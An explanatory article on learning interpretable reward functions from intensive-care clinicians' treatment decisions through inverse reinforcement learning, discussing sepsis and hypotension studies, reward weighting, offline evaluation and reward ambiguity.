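# Learning from Clinicians' Decisions: Interpretable Reward Models That Clinicians Can Audit

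## How a reward is learned from clinicians' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their decisions. It takes a record of what people did in a series of situations and infers a reward function, a formula that scores situations or actions, under which those decisions look optimal or nearly so. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and robotics and automated driving became its usual applications. In medicine, the decisions are treatments and the record is the patient's chart. A reward inferred from charts appeals to doctors more than a bare prediction because, if its form is simple enough, they can read it, compare it with what they mean to achieve, and reject the parts that make no clinical sense.

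An intensive-care doctor treating a patient with low blood pressure (hypotension) can give intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), both, or neither. Half an hour later, the doctor gets new readings and faces the same choice. Pressure that stays low can damage the organs, but vasopressors carry risks too, so the doctor tries to raise the pressure while keeping the vasopressor dose down.

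Researchers describe this kind of care as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment, as far as it is captured by data such as blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, laboratory results and age. An *action* is a treatment, including the choice to do nothing. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) compares them to the patient's biological system responding to the intervention. The *reward* is a score for each state or action. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step into the future. With a factor of 0.99 per half-hour step, a reward 24 hours from now counts about 62 per cent as much as the same reward now. A *policy* gives the treatment, or the probability of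 each treatment, in each state. The best policy for a given reward has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Modellers have to choose the time steps, actions and states before any learning starts. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez divided each patient's stay into half-hour steps and sorted fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, giving 25 possible actions. They used the latest readings as the state. This is a strong simplification, because a Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Learning "What-if" Explanations* (2020) objects that treatment generally depends on how a patient's measurements have developed over time. A blood pressure of 60 calls for a different response when it is rising than when it is falling. Modellers can include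 some of that history in the state, but then there are more states and less data for each one.

### Actions, goals and better policies

A machine can learn from such records in three ways. Behaviour cloning uses the patient's state to predict what the clinician will do. IRL infers the clinician's goal, in the form of a reward that would make their choices sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward first, and the algorithm uses the records to look for a policy that scores better on it. That policy may differ a good deal from what the clinicians did.

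Hand-written rewards are often crude. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis project that scored +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and notes that this reward leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay or lower cost. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) tried three rewards on 11,739 patient records: one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the estimated risk of death, and one on survival alone. It estimates that all three resulting policies earned more reward than the clinicians had. This comparison is only as meaningful as the rewards, because nobody had asked whether the clinicians were pursuing any of the three.

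Clinicians who are asked to explain a decision may leave out aims that seem too obvious to state. In an example from Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) explaining a vasopressor dose will probably mention raising the blood pressure but not the wish to keep the dose low. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is supposed to recover such unstated aims from the clinicians' choices.

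Behaviour cloning is hard to beat at predicting clinicians' actions. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez compared methods by action matching, the share of recorded decisions in which a learned policy picks the clinician's action. On patients held back from training, a cloned policy matched 73.7 per cent of decisions, and a policy derived from an IRL reward matched 71.1 per cent. The argument for IRL therefore has to rest on legibility and transfer. A reward shows how doctors trade blood pressure against vasopressor dose, whereas a cloned policy shows at what pressure they tend to start the drug. On transfer, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) argue in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* that cloned policies are brittle when decisions have long-run consequences or when conditions change, and that a learned reward generalises better.

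To gain this advantage, IRL requires an assumption that cloning does not. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, lists the conditions for healthcare: clinicians' behaviour must express a coherent reward, their decisions must be optimal or nearly so, and the records must cover enough of those decisions.

### One vasopressor decision in numbers

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low and only the next hour matters. A vasopressor raises the chance of normal pressure in an hour from 0.3 to 0.8. Let normal pressure have a reward of 1 and the drug a penalty *c*, which covers side effects, effort and everything else the doctor would rather avoid. The expected reward is then 0.8 − *c* for treating and 0.3 for waiting, so a doctor who maximises expected reward treats whenever *c* is below 0.5.

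An observer who sees the doctor treat and wants to infer *c* learns only that it is below 0.5. The chart looks the same whether the doctor considers the drug almost no burden (*c* = 0.01) or a serious one (*c* = 0.49). Seeing the doctor treat a thousand more identical patients would add no information about *c*.

The observer also needed the probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. If the drug raised the chance only to 0.5, the decision to treat would imply that *c* is below 0.2. Every inference about goals depends in this way on a belief about what treatments do, and strictly speaking, the relevant belief is the doctor's.

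### Features and the choice rule

Real rewards involve more than one measurement. The simplest form adds them up with weights:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *k* is the number of features. Each feature φ ("phi") is a number computed from the state and action, and each *w* is the weight of its feature. Learning the reward means finding these weights. The vasopressor example has two features, normal pressure and drug given, with weights 1 and −*c*.

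Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on a summary of behaviour that suits this form, the feature expectations of a policy:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step *t*, φ without a number is the whole list of features, and γ is the discount factor. Σₜ adds up over all steps, and E[… | π] averages over what may happen when someone follows π. For hypotension, the two entries of μ(π) are roughly the numbers of hours a patient can expect to spend at normal pressure and on the drug under π, with later hours counting less. The policy's total expected reward is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same total expected reward whatever the weights are. For the clinicians, μ is an average over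 the recorded stays.

What remains is a link from reward to choice. A rule under which doctors always take the best action fails at once on real charts, where patients with near-identical readings get different treatment. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a rule of graded preference. Many patterns of behaviour reproduce the recorded feature totals, and they chose the one that is most random otherwise, so that the model commits to nothing beyond what the data require. For choices among treatments the rule takes this form:

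π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The left side is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*. Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward from taking *a* now and following the same rule afterwards (the full theory adds a bonus for randomness in the later choices). The sum runs over every available action *b*, and exp is the exponential function. σ ("sigma") controls how random the choice is. When σ is near zero, the best action is almost always chosen, and as σ grows large, all actions become about equally likely.

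Ziebart and colleagues first applied the idea to whole routes driven by taxis, where a left turn always leads to the same street, but patients are less predictable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the route version is biased towards risky actions when outcomes are random. A 2010 revision, which gives the formula above, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the choices. Economists had derived the same formula decades earlier by assuming that the decision-maker always picks the best action but sees things the analyst does not, so the choices only look random to the analyst. For a doctor at the bedside, this is at least as plausible as assuming that the decisions are noisy.

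### The loop

Most IRL methods repeat the same four steps. Suppose σ is 1 and the records show that a doctor gave the vasopressor in 55 of 100 hours like the one above.

1. Propose a reward. Start with *c* = 0, a drug that costs nothing.
2. Find the policy that this reward implies. The choice rule gives treatment in 62 per cent of hours.
3. Compare the policy with the records. It uses 0.62 doses per hour and the doctor used 0.55, so the proposed reward makes the drug too attractive.
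4. Adjust the reward and return to step 2. At *c* = 0.2 the policy treats in 57 per cent of hours. At *c* = 0.3 it treats in 55 per cent, the two agree, and the loop stops.

The cycle is the same with many features. Ziebart and colleagues showed that, under the maximum-entropy rule, the gap between the recorded feature totals and the policy's totals gives the direction in which to move the weights, which makes step 4 mechanical.

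The loop gives a cost of 0.3, whereas the earlier argument gave only an upper limit of 0.5. It can give a single value partly because the doctor treated in some hours and not in others, and partly because σ is set to 1. With σ at 0.5, the same hundred hours give a cost of 0.4. If the doctor had treated in all hundred hours, the loop would never settle on a value, because lowering *c* further would always fit the records slightly better.

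Abbeel and Ng's 2004 loop handles step 4 differently. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection, repeating until the margin is very small. Abbeel and Ng proved that the result performs almost as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. They also warned that the method need not recover the reward itself. This hardly matters for a robot that only has to drive well, but it matters a great deal for a clinician who wants to read the weights. The proof covers only the policy because many different reward functions explain the same decisions equally well, a problem called reward ambiguity.

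### Working without a simulator

Step 3 is difficult because it requires the feature expectations of a policy that nobody has followed. In the one-hour example, we could calculate them from the two probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues had a map of more than 300,000 road segments in Pittsburgh, which showed where each turn led. Robotics researchers usually estimate feature expectations by running the candidate policy in a simulator. No comparable simulator exists for a patient in shock, and testing unfinished policies on real patients would often be unethical and costly, as Liu and colleagues say of trial and error in general. Medical IRL is therefore offline (or batch) learning, which means it learns only from existing records and cannot try a treatment to see what happens.

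The records often come from MIMIC, a family of public databases of intensive-care stays. The version of MIMIC-III that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used covers patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A later release, MIMIC-IV, adds more recent admissions. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez kept the 16,502 patients who were over 15 and had between 6 and 360 hours of data. For each patient they extracted 11 fixed items, including age, weight, sex, ethnicity and severity scores at admission, and 18 measurements that change over time, including mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate, creatinine, oxygen saturation and white-cell count. For each half hour, a flag beside each measurement shows whether staff took a new reading. The extract also includes vasopressor doses and fluids, but not what doctors hoped a dose would do.

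Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez built a substitute for the simulator to estimate from such tables how patients would fare under an untried policy. To simulate a given treatment in a given state, their program finds the most similar recorded patients who received that treatment and takes the next state from one of them. Each simulated step therefore stays close to something that happened to a real patient. The method is weaker where few similar patients received the treatment, because the program then has to widen its search to less similar patients or to a neighbouring dose.

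Lee and colleagues estimated the feature expectations directly, without simulated patients. Their neural network relies on the fact that the features a patient will accumulate from now on equal this step's features plus the discounted features from the next step onward. Each recorded transition from one state to the next can therefore serve as a training example, even for a policy other than the clinicians'. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the method came close to expert performance with about a tenth of the data that earlier offline methods needed, and it matched or outperformed pure imitation. Researchers can check a learned policy for those tasks in a simulator, but they have no such simulator for sepsis, the clinical problem Lee and colleagues studied next.

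Both teams start the loop from a cloned policy instead of a random one. A random policy would give vasopressors to patients with high blood pressure and withhold them from patients in shock, and the charts contain almost no examples of what happens next. Estimates for such a policy would be close to guesswork, and Lee and colleagues warn that the loop may then fail to converge. Starting from a cloned policy keeps the search near what doctors do, so an offline method compares the clinicians mainly with policies that resemble theirs.

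Rawat and Rust describe an improved estimation method, GLADIUS, which Kang and colleagues published in 2025. It trains one neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, then discounts the second value and subtracts it from the first to get the reward. It needs no model of how patients respond, and its error provably shrinks as the data grow if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true values. However, someone must first fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, which is a clinical judgement when the patient is in shock.

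## Why healthcare is a leading test case for reward learning

Five claims support testing reward learning in medicine: medical goals are hard to write down as a formula, algorithms may not experiment freely on patients, hospitals hold large records of expert decisions, experts can judge what an algorithm has learned, and errors are serious enough to justify the effort. Each claim is true up to a point, but some objections to them limit what a medical test can prove.

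### Medical goals are hard to write down

In their 2021 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, Chadi and Mousannif argue that a clinician who writes a reward by hand draws on personal experience, which differs between clinicians, so the reward may misrepresent what others are trying to do. It may also miss something everyone would agree on. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warn that an algorithm rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets could give excessive vasopressor doses and harm patients in the long run.

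A small gap in the definition of a reward can lead an algorithm to optimise for the wrong thing. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies on simulated cancer patients whose treatment can pause and restart, to delay tumour progression. Under the study's main definition of progression, the learned policy gave an average of 50 progression-free months, against 30 for AT50, a clinical rule for pausing treatment. An alternative definition counts tumour growth only while the patient is on the drug, so growth during a break is ignored. Under that definition, a rule that withholds the drug whenever permitted reaches 53.8 months, and the policies trained on that definition also reach 53.8.

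### The AI Clinician

The best-known hand-written reward in medicine is the one used by the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the system in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. In each state, the system chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. Its reward, the same one that Riachi and colleagues found incomplete, is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient has died, with no intermediate rewards.

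The team then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not cover 90 days. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI policy's at 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent.

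No patient received this treatment, so the 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform using records of decisions made under another one. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors made decisions similar to the new policy's, and almost no weight to those treated quite differently.

Jeter and colleagues criticized the work in 2019, finding among other things that a policy of giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors when judged by the same method. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy matches only the treatment of patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that this bias had inflated the AI Clinician's score, since it recommends more vasopressor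 than doctors gave. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people in shock.

The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted more weight on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials comparing blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels yet worsen long-term survival. They chose 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients.

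*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that rewarding survival alone also has a drawback, because it ignores any deterioration along the way and leaves the algorithm to infer which decisions led to the final score. In the AI Clinician's data, the average patient went through about 14 four-hour steps before that score.

Adding interim rewards helps with this but forces someone to choose weights. Luo and colleagues give the formula of one such reward from earlier sepsis projects. It uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen:

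reward = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is above zero and unchanged, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The reward at the patient's final step adds 15 for survival or subtracts 15 for death. The tanh function flattens large changes, so a fall in lactate can add at most 2 points. A fall of 1 mmol/L adds about 1.5 points, and a one-point improvement in SOFA adds 0.125. That fall in lactate therefore counts about as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA, which is half the range of the organ-failure scale. Few doctors would endorse this weighting if someone described it to them in words.

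Luo and colleagues also tested a reward that subtracts an early-warning score, rescaled to 0–1, at every four-hour step and subtracts another 1 if the patient dies. Two steps at a score of 0.5 therefore reduce the total reward by as much as a death does.

### OVISS and the price of an hour

Seven years after the AI Clinician, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, addressed a narrower question with data from many more hospitals. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second one, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to add it. OVISS used reinforcement learning to look for a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. It drew on 14,453 patients in four datasets. The study derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals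 and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

A critical-care review site set out the full reward in May 2025, in The Bottom Line's *OVISS*:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −20 |
| The patient survives the hour | +1 |
| The SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean blood pressure rises from below 65 mmHg to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
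| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients in the outside hospitals, where doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose. When the doctors' choice agreed with the rule, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

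This is an association, because doctors chose who received vasopressin rather than assigning it at random. Doctors who started it early may also have watched their patients more closely, a possibility that Kalimouttou and colleagues raise. The records also omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it. The team calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement with the rule and mortality by a ratio of about 1.46. That would not be an unusually strong association for something like prompt control of an infection.

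The study did pass some checks. For example, agreement with the rule was not significantly associated with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, an outcome it could not have affected. But as The Bottom Line notes, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

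The result also depended on the points in the table. It lost statistical significance when the team weighted the components of the reward equally, and also when they used two-hour steps. The Bottom Line's reviewer, a clinician, considered the values arbitrary and gave an example. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets 24 points for survival. A patient who dies there after 44 hours gets 44, loses 20, and also ends with 24. OVISS discounted each later hour by 1 per cent, and with that discount the patient who died scores slightly higher on these two items, with 22.8 points to 21.4.

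### What happens when the weights change

Other teams have varied the reward on purpose. Lu, Shahn and colleagues compared short-term and long-term rewards in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, a 2020 study of 7,956 sepsis patients. The short-term reward was the change in a patient's predicted risk of death, while the long-term rewards combined survival over a year with organ function at the end of the stay. The recommended treatments were sensitive to the choice of reward, but also to the length of the time steps and even to the random numbers that start the training, so not every difference between two published policies comes from their rewards.

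Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, measured the effect of the weights more directly. They used 1,118 Dutch intensive-care admissions for covid-19 to learn ventilator settings, with one set of rewards for good gas exchange along the way and another for the final outcome. Of 138,240 candidate policies, 17,182 scored well under the balance of rewards that had produced them. When the team rescored these under five other balances, with weighting factors from 0.25 to 8, 44 per cent no longer did well. The rest still did, which suggests that researchers can find policies that score well even when people disagree about the weights.

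Offline learning makes the problem worse. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) observes that an algorithm that cannot safely try out new treatments depends heavily on the reward it learned from. A bad reward is also harder to notice when learning from a hospital database than in a game, where it soon produces visibly silly play, because the output is a table of recommended doses and a high estimated score.

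Zhao (2026) concludes in a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that the choice of weights is partly a moral question. Death is an important signal but a rare one, a reward for short stays can encourage premature discharge, and combining several aims in one formula requires judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Zhao therefore wants researchers to make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis and to vary at least the weights or time horizons that matter most. If small changes lead to very different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". By this standard, although the OVISS results mention it in only half a sentence, the loss of significance under equal weights is one of the study's main findings.

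All this supports the claim that medical goals are hard to write down, but it does not show that doctors' decisions are a better source. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues say that clinicians often balance short-term and long-term goals badly, for instance by giving too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which harms organ function later. An IRL algorithm trained on those decisions would correctly infer that the doctors value good short-term readings. Someone would still have to judge whether that goal is worth adopting.

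### Algorithms may not experiment on patients

As Lu and colleagues point out, researchers can evaluate a game-playing algorithm by letting it play, but they may not let a medical algorithm try out treatments, so they have to rely on old records. Methods that extract more from those records are therefore appealing.

Even if IRL recovered the doctors' reward perfectly, anyone who wanted to derive a better policy from it would still have to try the policy on patients or estimate its effects from old records. Chadi and Mousannif regard the first as impossible and the second as still unreliable. They suggest that researchers could instead use IRL only to extract the reward and show clinicians which variables seem to drive good treatment, without handing any decisions to an algorithm. This aim is more modest than automating treatment, and it fits the idea of an audit better.

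Medicine allows experiments, but not unrestricted trial and error. Randomised trials have compared both blood-pressure targets and vasopressin regimens. But a trial can compare only a few treatment plans, and a rule that adjusts treatment every hour based on a dozen measurements has far more variants than any trial could test. Reward learning can suggest which variants are worth testing in a trial.

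### Records of expert decisions are plentiful

Intensive care produces unusually dense data. Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on a database of more than 3.3 million admissions, but much of it was unusable for their purpose. They excluded 331 of its 459 intensive-care units, largely because the units had recorded drugs and fluids too rarely, and they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone.

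The supply of useful data shrinks further when researchers evaluate a new policy, because only patients whose treatment resembled what the policy recommends carry much weight. If a policy agreed with the doctors 70 per cent of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps, it would agree with them on all 14 steps for fewer than one patient in a hundred. Gottesman and colleagues report that a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients had an effective sample of only a few dozen. They conclude that such data are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

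This objection applies less to IRL than to the search for better policies. The task in IRL is to explain the decisions doctors made, and every recorded decision is relevant to that task, although rare treatments remain a weak point.

Plentiful records can also be misleading. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of very sick patients who receive fluids earlier than others and die more often. A careless analyst would conclude that early fluids are harmful. A reward-learning algorithm that makes the same error will infer that doctors who give fluids early want something other than the patient's survival.

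### Experts can judge the result

A doctor can read a six-line reward in a minute and find a flaw in it without access to the data or the code, as the example of the patient who dies after 44 hours shows. Inspecting a policy can be just as revealing. Among the policies that had passed all their numerical tests, Roggeveen and colleagues found one with a marked bias against a particular combination of ventilator pressure and oxygen. They thought this bias could disqualify the policy from use, and they could see it only by plotting how the model valued each action.

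Experts are better at spotting an absurd reward than at certifying a correct one, because on many questions they have no agreed answer to compare it with. Sepsis has no universally accepted treatment, according to *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017). *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that only 9 per cent of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Specialists may therefore reject a learned reward either because it is wrong or because it differs from their own hospital's habits.

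Auditing by clinicians is also circular, because IRL infers the reward from clinicians' decisions and clinicians then judge it. If a whole profession shares a mistaken habit, the algorithm will learn it and the reviewers may not recognize it as a mistake. Evidence about patients' outcomes is the natural check, but it requires estimating treatment effects from records, which is difficult.

### Errors are costly enough to justify the effort

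Few other fields could benefit as much as healthcare from better routine decisions. Sepsis accounts for more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to Kalimouttou and colleagues. Komorowski and colleagues estimated in 2018 that even a small percentage reduction in sepsis mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide.

High stakes also raise the standard of proof. Zhao argues that the evidence required for a policy should grow with how immediate and irreversible its actions are. He also warns against expressing absolute prohibitions as large penalties, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. For example, a penalty of 100 points for a forbidden dose still permits that dose whenever the expected gain exceeds 100. A clinician who reads a learned reward should therefore ask which limits are set outside it. IRL has particular trouble with prohibitions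 because, if doctors never violate one, their records can't be used to estimate how large a gain would lead them to do so.

### Healthcare compared with driving and robotics

In driving and robotics, researchers can check a learned reward by running the resulting policy in a simulator or on a machine. Medicine also has simulators, including *EpiCare* (2024), a benchmark that imitates long-term patient care, and MedGym, introduced in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But the physics of a robot arm is well understood, while a simulated patient responds to a drug as its programmers expect a real patient to. MedGym's developers found that conclusions about which policies are good changed with the test conditions, such as whether treatment came at fixed or flexible intervals.

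Komorowski and colleagues used the AI Clinician's model to generate 2.5 million artificial patient histories under the doctors' own policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5 per cent. This match shows that the model reproduces what happened under ordinary treatment, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under a policy that nearly doubles the use of vasopressors.

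Feedback is also slower and less informative in medicine. When a robot drops a cup, the mistake is obvious within a second, and the robot can repeat the attempt a thousand times. A septic patient's outcome may take 90 days to emerge and depends on much besides the drugs. The doctor also never learns how the same patient would have fared under another treatment. *EpiCare* lists sparse rewards, short treatment episodes, incomplete observations and differences between patients among the features that make healthcare hard for existing methods.

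Goals are also less settled in intensive care than in driving. Drivers differ over speed and comfort, but they all want to arrive without hitting anyone, and an observer can usually tell whether they did. Intensive-care doctors all want the patient to live, yet they disagree about which blood pressure to aim for. Roggeveen and colleagues mention that patients may also differ, with some putting survival first and others quality of life, which would call for different rewards.

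On all three counts, healthcare is the worse place to find out whether an IRL method recovers the true reward, because nobody knows the true reward and a wrong one may never be detected. But a medical reward is made up of quantities such as lactate and blood pressure, which the clinicians who review it use every day. They also have a strong reason to read the reward first, since they have no safe way to try things out. Medicine is therefore a good test of whether legible rewards help people find mistakes, provided that researchers establish the accuracy of their methods in simulations where they know the true reward.

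### How much of this has reached patients

Zhao's review, from September 2026, sorts the evidence for a treatment policy into six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Reasons for the chosen states, actions and reward; review by those affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden differences between patients |
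| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests across patient groups, reward weights and shifts in practice |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real work? | Silent trials, randomised studies, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to change, repeated audits |

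A silent trial runs the system on live patients without showing its advice to anyone. The AI Clinician paper and OVISS did not include one. Both estimated a policy's value from records and tested the policy on other hospitals' records, and OVISS added extensive stress tests. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device". *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later built on the AI Clinician to study how clinicians react to such recommendations. Roggeveen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that bedside support from reinforcement learning was still far from reality.

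Zhao reviews the literature through 2025 and describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". The review could not pool results from prospective evaluations because there were too few and their outcomes varied too much. Studies of acute-care treatment typically train policies on data from one or two intensive-care databases and compare estimated scores.

Reinforcement learning has been used with people more often outside intensive care than in it. Health apps have used it to decide when to send prompts about exercise or medication, and some researchers have tested these prompts in micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly assign each participant at random to a prompt or no prompt. Most such studies measure the immediate response, such as whether someone takes a walk, rather than lasting health. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two reports from 2024, one with clinical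 results from a system that advises people with diabetes on insulin injections and one from the REINFORCE trial of personalised messages about taking medicines. Zhao cites a 2014 study in which reinforcement learning controlled the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers.

These applications avoid some of the difficulties of sepsis. A badly timed message does little harm. Blood glucose and depth of anaesthesia respond to treatment within hours or minutes, and doctors broadly agree on the target ranges. But a hand-written reward is easier to get right when feedback is quick and the goal is settled, so the treatments that are easiest to test on patients often have the least need for a reward learned from doctors' decisions.

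## How far clinicians' decisions determine a reward

Clinicians can learn something from a reward inferred from charts only if the charts narrow down what that reward can be. The remaining uncertainty is called reward ambiguity, and defining it exactly requires a model of the clinician. This model is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, such as "always choose the best treatment" or the graded choice rule of Ziebart and colleagues. Two rewards are equivalent under that rule if they lead to the same policy, and a reward's ambiguity is the set of all rewards equivalent to it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out this set for the three rules that most IRL methods assume. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so adding patients does not shrink the set.

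### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the clinicians'. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a less obvious example, a reward that is positive for whatever the clinician did in each state and zero for the alternatives. This reward fits every decision but doesn't show what the clinician was trying to achieve. Under the graded choice rule, a zero reward would mean that clinicians choose all treatments equally often, so the rule excludes it, but many other rewards still fit the decisions.

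Clinicians' decisions alone do not determine the scale of a reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Under the graded rule, it also makes choices less random, but an analyst who does not know σ, the randomness of the doctor's choices, cannot distinguish a large reward with a large σ from a small reward with a small σ, so only the ratios between weights are meaningful.

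Other ambiguities arise because the records lack the decisions needed to measure a trade-off. If a doctor always treats, the decisions give only an upper limit on the drug's penalty in the reward, as in the earlier vasopressor example. A patient's age is an extreme case because no treatment changes it. Over a fixed period, age adds the same amount to every plan's reward, so any weight on it fits the decisions equally well.

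Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It changes a reward R into another reward R′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s′* is the state that follows *s*, and Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the features φ) is the potential, a number the analyst can choose freely for each state. Over a whole course of treatment, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which no treatment can change.

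Suppose a patient's blood pressure is either low or normal. A drug brings low pressure to normal within the hour, low pressure stays low without it, and normal pressure stays normal. The doctor values an hour at normal pressure at 1 and the drug at −0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now let Φ be 5 for normal pressure and 0 for low:

| Pressure and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
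| Low, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Low, give the drug | −0.5 | 4 |
| Normal, wait | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normal, give the drug | 0.5 | 0 |

With the original reward, normal pressure from now on is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Treating low pressure at once is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, and waiting an hour before treating is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. With the shaped reward, normal pressure from now on is worth 5, but treating at once is worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 and waiting an hour is again worth 7.65. For a patient who starts at normal pressure, shaping lowers the value of every plan by exactly 5. In each state, the two rewards give the same best treatment and the same gaps in value between treatments, so the graded rule can't separate them either. Yet a doctor who reads the two rewards will draw opposite conclusions about the drug, because the first column penalizes its use and the second rewards giving it to a patient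 with low pressure as much as eight hours of normal pressure.

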